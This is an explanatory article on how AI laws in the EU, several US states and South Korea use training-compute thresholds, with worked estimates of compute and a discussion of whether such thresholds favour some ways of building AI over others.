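# Training-compute thresholds in AI regulation and how they treat different kinds of AI

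## What training compute is and why regulators count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Several laws use this total to decide which models are subject to the strictest rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

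Lawmakers count training compute because using more of it has tended to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it or it fails. How well that reasoning holds depends on where a model's ability comes from.

### A total, not a speed

Training compute is the total number of operations performed in training a model, while the FLOP per second that chip makers advertise measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer would need about 53,000 of them, all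 at full speed, to reach 10^25 FLOP in a week.

The revoked US order contained both kinds of number. Besides its threshold for models, it had a reporting rule for computing clusters that could perform more than a certain number of operations per second, whether or not anyone trained a model on them.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

A model consists of a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in a pattern called the architecture. Training changes the parameters to improve the model's outputs. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program compares them with the real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

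Pre-training yields a model that can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Every use of the model after training is called inference. The model computes an answer to a user's question, and its parameters do not change.

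Historically, pre-training took nearly all the computation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, on example answers took about 1% as much computation as pre-training it. For DeepSeek-R1, a later model trained to reason at length before it answers, they cite an estimate that post-training took around 20% of the training compute. They say they would probably not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier. Most developers publish no breakdown, so the evidence is limited and relies heavily on these two cases.

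### Two ways to estimate the total

Nobody needs to count the operations one by one. For a language model, a developer can get close to the total from two design choices:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change each parameter takes about four more.

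Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Training the same model on twice as many tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that relate each token to the ones before it, whose number grows with the length of the text. This makes little difference for most models. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations with the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. The formula also assumes a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in every step. Many developers now build "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parts. For these models, N should be the number of parameters active at a time.

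The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP takes 26 days, and the longer run, with twice the text, takes 52.

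Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute from public information. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image generator whose public description lists 200,000 chip-hours of training on A100s. At a rounded peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, its training compute is about 10^23 FLOP.

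Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model trained with 10^24 operations from one trained with 10^26, but not to settle a close case. A developer who carefully estimates 9 × 10^24 may have used 1.17 × 10^25.

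The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the compute needed for inference. Answering a question doesn't adjust the parameters, so the 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it generates, or 2 × 10^14 for a thousand-token answer. The whole training run took as much compute as 45 billion such answers. A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would generate that many in 45 days.

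### What scaling laws predict

An empirical finding links training compute to what a model can do. Researchers measure a language model's prediction error as loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) credits Rosenfeld and colleagues with discovering in 2020 that loss falls along a power law as parameters and data grow. In a power law, each tenfold increase in the input shrinks the loss by roughly the same proportion. Kaplan and colleagues soon afterwards named such regularities scaling laws and worked out what they implied for language models.

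Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so it increases when either one grows. The European Commission gives this as a reason to prefer compute, since one threshold can replace separate ones for model size and training set size.

However, loss is an average over every kind of text. Very little of that text consists of long multiplication or chemistry, so the average can fall steadily while a given skill stays flat and then suddenly improves. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because an answer with four out of five digits right is marked wrong. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that getting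 the exact answer is often what matters. That seems right for a regulator concerned with, for example, whether an attack on a computer network works.

Abilities can depart from the smooth curve in ways other than jumps. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Results also depended on which text was used to measure loss. On a test of conversational questions, one body of training text looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on program code. The evidence comes from two research projects, one of which trained no models larger than a billion parameters, so it may not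 fully apply to models near a legal threshold.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a more favourable result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss corresponded to capability, even across different architectures, as long as the training data stayed the same. This is more useful to a company planning its next model than to a regulator, who has to compare companies that train on different and mostly secret data.

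Average scores across many tasks follow compute more predictably than single skills do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Yet compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models. The rest was explained by who built the model, when, and how well that particular model turned out. Among models from the major developers, after allowing for the developer, the date and the amount of compute, those at the 90th percentile for efficiency got 41 times as much out of each FLOP as those at the 10th.

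Compute explains more of the performance of the very best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of the best model in their first period and 88% in their last. Compute is therefore a decent guide to which models lead the field, but a poor one to how the others rank. The study's data end in early 2025 and come from a time when pre-training still took up most of the budget.

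### Why regulators settled on it

Heim and Koessler made the fullest early case for using compute as a regulatory measure, and Erben and colleagues made much the same case for the EU. Heim co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent.

Heim and Koessler first argue that compute tracks capability, and through it risk. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, acknowledging that the argument relies on a chain of imperfect correlations from compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. Risk also depends on factors that training doesn't determine, such as how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

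The more practical reason to count training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, from decisions it has to make by then. Regulators can test a model's capabilities only once it is finished and count its users only once it is released. Erben and colleagues think a developer would normally know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that the model will cross a threshold. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, during training.

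Outsiders can also check the number, at least in principle. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and it can report this without seeing the training data or the design of the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that, in the three jurisdictions it compares, nobody has yet set up an independent technical way to check the number. Regulators there rely on the figures developers report.

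Training is also expensive enough that a university group or a small start-up is unlikely to cross a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP by accident, and the companies that do cross one can afford some paperwork. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. They call their assumed rent of $1.80 an hour for an H100 optimistic, and their figures also imply that the chips reach around 70% of their 16-bit peak, above the range that Erben and colleagues report. At 40%, the smaller run would cost about $12.5 million. The protection for small developers weakens over time as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of a run of a given size to a tenth in about seven years.

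Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test without weakening it much otherwise, but cutting compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model. Methods do improve, however. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods of their data. Heim and Koessler reasonably regard such gains as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but the gains still mean that a model with a given level of ability can come to fall below a fixed threshold.

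For these reasons, neither work recommends basing much on the compute figure alone. Heim and Koessler would use it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, much as EU law uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to select online platforms for extra duties. Opinion has since divided. *Beyond Training* (2026) still calls compute thresholds a useful pre-screen, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

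### Four sources of ability

Nearly all of these advantages depend on the assumption that a model's ability comes mainly from a very large training run that its developer carries out, which isn't true of every system. Here, a paradigm means a way of building AI, defined by where the system's ability comes from. Four paradigms matter for a compute threshold.

Counting training compute works best for large pre-training runs, which are the case the scaling laws describe. A system can instead draw much of its ability from inference compute, the computation it uses after training, by working longer on each problem. For example, it might write out a chain of reasoning or make several attempts and keep the best. Ability can also come from distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on the outputs of another, usually larger model. The student then benefits from computation that someone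 may have done long before. Finally, ability can come from specialised data and structure. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with a leading language model because its makers built it for one kind of problem.

Developers combine these paradigms freely. A single product may start from a large pre-trained model, learn from a teacher model and then reason for minutes over a hard question, so the paradigm it is classed under is the main source of its ability but rarely the only one.

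## The laws that set a threshold and what crossing it triggers

A compute threshold can create a legal presumption or form part of a legal definition. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise, and the European Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Laws in California, New York and Illinois define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities.

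The difference matters most for models that get their ability from inference compute, a teacher model or specialised data. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, EU officials could decide to apply the strictest rules to it, while officials in the three states would need the legislature to amend the law.

### The EU's lower line, at 10^23

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for models apply to the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name. The provider can be based anywhere in the world.

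The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this definition includes no number, a small developer may be unsure whether the rules apply, so the European Commission supplied one in its July 2025 guidelines. It regards a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers use roughly that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, such a model would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

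This line is only indicative, and the guidelines allow exceptions above and below it. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather is too narrow to be general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

Article 53 places fairly modest duties on providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release the model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties.

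### The EU's upper line, at 10^25

The heaviest duties apply to what the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short). Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is difficult to test, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute, the total across the stages that count, exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The EU's 2026 revision of the Act kept this threshold, as shown in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026.

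Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware that holds it against intruders. The Commission considers a model's life to begin when the large pre-training run starts, so a provider's work on risk may have to begin well before release. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

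The 100-billion-parameter model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP counts only as a general-purpose model, so its provider has just the documentation and copyright duties. The version trained on twice as much text used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it falls under the presumption.

Article 52 then requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or the provider learning that it will, whichever comes first. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider reached it. A provider whose first estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, since later training can push it over.

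### How a provider can contest the presumption

A provider that thinks its model doesn't belong in the class can argue so when it notifies the European Commission, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission asks for evidence of what the model can do or is likely to do, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and strongly advises adding details of the architecture, data and training methods. The arguments have to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, not merely raise a doubt about it.

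The Commission places a model with high-impact capabilities in the class even if safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests. It treats those safeguards as one way of managing the risk. If a provider contests the presumption, the duties still apply until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts later change substantially.

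The procedure is more than a formality because, according to the Commission, "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level, since the most advanced models keep improving. The Commission will also consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. It would have been hard to argue that a model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP didn't belong in the class when the leading models had used little more than that, but its provider has a much better case once the leading models have used fifty times as much. The presumption therefore becomes easier to rebut for models near the threshold as the leading models advance, even if the threshold stays the same.

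### How the Commission can designate a model

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which include training compute, the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only if it has new reasons.

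The EU uses designation to cover capable models that needed little training compute. The Act defines the class by capability, so a model below the compute threshold already meets the legal test if it matches the most advanced models. The practical weakness is that its provider generally has no duty to report it. Until the Commission adopts further criteria, only the compute threshold, or a related one for modified models, triggers that duty, so the Commission or its experts must find any other model themselves.

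A provider that crosses the threshold without telling the Commission is worse off than one whose model is designated while below it. The Commission can still designate the model, the duties apply from when the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

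The threshold is easier to change than the rest of the Act. The Commission can amend it through a delegated act, a secondary rule that does not require the EU to pass a new law. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

### The revoked US executive order

President Biden introduced the 10^26 threshold into US policy with Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about its training plans, how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of its safety tests. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data.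 Companies did not need permission to train or release models.

The order set the number provisionally and required the Secretary of Commerce to define lasting technical conditions. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

The threshold outlived the order because state legislators had already begun to use it. The three state laws copy both the order's number and its wording, "integer or floating-point operations", which covers whole-number as well as floating-point arithmetic.

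### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

California came close to enacting a much stricter law in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation at market prices. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described these models as so advanced that none was yet known to exist. The bill would have required developers to adopt a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties.

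The cost condition would have mattered more over time. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million. At that price, a developer would have had to use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million. If computation became ten times cheaper, as their figures suggest it would in about seven years, the developer would have had to use about 1.4 × 10^27. Falling prices let more developers reach a fixed compute threshold, but because a model also had to meet the cost condition, they would have increased the amount of computation each developer could use before the law applied.

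Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether its use involved high-risk settings, critical decisions or sensitive data.

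Wiener replied that the veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, saying that leading AI researchers had helped shape it. He said that the veto meant companies building an extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Wiener had a point. If small models can be dangerous, that is a reason to cover some of them too, not to exempt the largest. Newsom's other complaint, about harmless uses of large systems, is an argument for a narrower law. But Newsom's question about the right test was fair, and SB 1047 did not address it well. Unlike the European Commission, officials would have had no power under the bill to designate a dangerous model that fell below the threshold.

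### SB 53 keeps the number

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts to propose a different framework, according to the same committee's analysis of the next bill, *SB 53* (2025). He signed that bill, also by Wiener, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law.

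SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised. The enacted text, reproduced by the legal database AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather would therefore fall outside the law, however much computation its training took.

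A revenue condition replaced the cost condition. A developer that has trained or started to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional obligations.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model that covers, for example, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,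 or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological weapon and a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. It must summarise its risk assessments in its transparency reports and, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models inside the company. The law mostly requires developers to publish their safety practices and follow them. Unlike SB 1047, it does not forbid the release of any model.

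Only large frontier developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An investor-funded company with little revenue that trains a frontier model must still publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. The EU can fine a big company far more, up to 3% of turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion.

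SB 53 provides no procedure for contesting the threshold and no power to designate models below it. Whether a foundation model is a frontier model depends only on whether it took more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how it compares with its rivals. The example model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which the EU presumes to pose systemic risk, would need more than five times as much computation before the California law applied. Even a company that is already a large frontier developer owes no transparency report for a new model below the threshold, and the law only encourages it to report incidents involving such a model.

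The whistleblower protections are wider. They cover catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, so an employee who handles safety incidents can also report such a risk from one of the company's smaller models.

The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does well on the first two. The department can recommend changes, but the legislature would have to make them.

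### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, used a different test. According to a summary by the legal news service JD Supra, it defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. The law also covered some models made by distillation.

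Hochul had negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. A start-up that has spent $300 million on training and earned almost nothing would have been a large developer under the first version but is not one now. The amendment also removed the clause on distillation and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

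The amended bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is close to California's SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same definition of a foundation model, and it requires nearly the same framework and transparency report. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and pay a share of that office's costs, before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The law exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

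The new office will be able to make rules and may add reporting or publication requirements, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act gives the office no explicit power to designate a model below 10^26, but from 2028 the office will recommend amendments to the legislature.

Illinois adopted the same threshold in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Like the New York law, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the $500 million revenue test, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

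The framework and the audits start a year later, on 1 January 2028. Each year a large frontier developer will have to hire an auditor with proven competence in the safety of frontier models to check its compliance with the law's framework requirements. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets auditors see unredacted copies of documents that the developer publishes only in part. An audit gives outsiders some assurance about a developer's conduct, but it doesn't decide which models the law should cover.

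### Federal law and pre-emption

Congress could override (pre-empt) all three state laws by passing a federal one. President Trump has pushed for this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions the executive order he signed in December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. In it, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for proposals for a federal law. The order could not repeal any state law by itself.

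When Illinois acted in July 2026, federal law still did not prevent it from doing so. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national framework without a federal law. That seems right for companies that sell nationwide, since they would gain little from preparing a different safety framework for each state.

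All three state laws let a developer meet some of its state duties by following an approved federal standard. Illinois sets the strictest condition, requiring the federal regime to include independent audits. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The US government still uses compute thresholds for other purposes. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bars Americans from certain investments in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and requires notice of some investments when the system was trained with more than 10^23. The rule restricts investors and puts no safety duties on the developers.

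### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also ties safety duties to training compute. Article 32 leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP, so the government can change it without a vote in parliament. Developers of systems that meet the decree's criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

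### The thresholds compared

| Instrument | Training compute | Added conditions | Main duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP (indicative, from the guidelines) | Generates text or speech, or images or video from text; broad ability | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
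| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption that providers can contest) | General-purpose model; the Commission can also designate models below the number | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Lower number for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
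| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, limits on release | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations (part of a definition) | Foundation model; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports; published framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
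| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations (part of a definition) | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations (part of a definition) | As in California | As in New York, plus yearly independent audits for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
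| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP (set by decree) | Further criteria in the decree | Risk management and incident response | In force since January 2026; no fines for at least the first year |

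## What it means for a threshold to favour one way of building AI

A compute threshold favours one way of building AI if models built that way tend to escape the strictest rules while equally risky models built in other ways do not. Any simple test misjudges some models. If those mistakes were spread evenly across the different ways of building AI, the threshold would be inaccurate but not biased.

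### Three effects on two models

Two hypothetical models, Heavy and Light, could do equal harm, for example because both can guide an amateur through the same cyberattack. Heavy took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly all of it in one large pre-training run. Light took 5 × 10^24, a sixth as much, because part of its ability came from another source, such as a teacher model. EU law presumes that Heavy poses systemic risk but treats Light as an ordinary general-purpose model. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover neither, because both took less than 10^26 FLOP.

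A rule is under-inclusive when it fails to cover a model that poses the risk the rule is aimed at. If both Heavy and Light are dangerous, the EU threshold is under-inclusive because it misses Light. The state thresholds are under-inclusive too, but they miss both models and so don't favour either. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers a model that doesn't pose the risk. If both models are harmless, the EU threshold is over-inclusive because it makes Heavy's developer evaluate and report on the model unnecessarily. Because the models are equally risky, a threshold that falls between them must be wrong about one of them, but you can't tell which without knowing how dangerous they are.

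A threshold can also give developers an incentive to build differently. A company that planned to train Heavy might read the law and build Light instead. This incentive differs from under-inclusion and over-inclusion, which are errors in how the law classifies existing models and would occur even if no developer knew about the law. The incentive affects which models developers build, and it can do so even where the threshold makes no error. For example, if a company cuts its training run to stay below the threshold and ends up with a weaker, harmless model, the law is right not to cover that model, but it has still changed what the company built.

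Moving the threshold can't prevent it from both covering harmless models and missing dangerous ones. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at the level of ability that Heavy and Light share. Developers who rely on pre-training reach that level at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and those who use Light's method reach it at 5 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^25 then needlessly covers pre-trained models between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25, and it misses dangerous models built like Light between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25. Raising it to 3 × 10^25 would exempt the harmless pre-trained models but miss more of the dangerous ones built like Light. Lowering it to 5 × 10^24 would cover all the dangerous models but also more harmless pre-trained ones.

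### The charge of bias

The critics' case against the threshold can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lawmakers use the threshold to find models that pose a high risk.
2. Paradigms differ in how much ability a developer gets from each FLOP of training.
3. The law counts only training FLOP.
4. So the law treats equally risky models differently, depending on how their developers built them.

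Lawmakers also want to spare companies that can't afford the paperwork, which is why the three state laws add a revenue condition. A law with both aims may deliberately treat equal risks differently. Heim and Koessler add that regulators impose duties on advanced models because those models might be dangerous, not because anyone knows that they are. On that view, the threshold identifies models that go beyond what people have tested. This helps justify covering Heavy, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out Light, since a new method that achieves the same ability with a sixth of the compute is hardly better understood.

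Equally able models can pose different risks. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives the example of two models trained with the same number of FLOP, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, although the one with safety training is less likely to do harm. Comparisons between paradigms nearly always measure ability, so they show at most that the threshold treats equally able models differently.

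### Whether ability per FLOP differs between paradigms

Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the language-model company Cohere, spends most of her essay defending the premise about ability per FLOP. She points out that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes this to cleaner data, better training methods and techniques that add little or nothing to training compute.

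These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because they count parameters, and a small model can take as much compute to train as a big one if its developer uses more text. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training 120 billion on 1 trillion. Many of the comparisons also set a newer model against an older one built in much the same way, which is evidence of progress across the whole field rather than of one paradigm's advantage over another.

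Efficiency also varies widely within a single paradigm. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between efficient and inefficient models from major developers, much larger than the sixfold gap between Heavy and Light, and their models came from a period when most developers relied on pre-training. Much of a threshold's error may therefore be unrelated to paradigms.

Hooker's evidence about different kinds of models supports the charge of bias more directly. Models that write code or analyse biological data typically need less training compute than general language models, while models that serve many languages need more, because each extra language uses some of the model's capacity. She concludes that a single threshold "may penalize some types of models and reward others". Adding thirty languages to a model can push it over the threshold without giving it any new dangerous ability, which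 would be over-inclusion. The difference is largest for specialised biological tools, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that these take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models.

Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Hooker cites research, also cited by Heim and Koessler, which found that techniques for doing this can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that using extra compute when a model answers could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it.

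Heim and Koessler think such gains matter less than they appear to. If every developer can use the same techniques, all models improve and their ranking stays roughly the same. Some techniques even work better on larger models, which would widen the lead of those above the threshold. They wrote this in 2024 and expected pre-training to remain critical for the foreseeable future. By their reasoning, a critic who claims that a technique creates a bias between paradigms still has to prove that some developers use it much more than others, or that it helps models below the threshold more than those above.

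### Whether the law counts only FLOP

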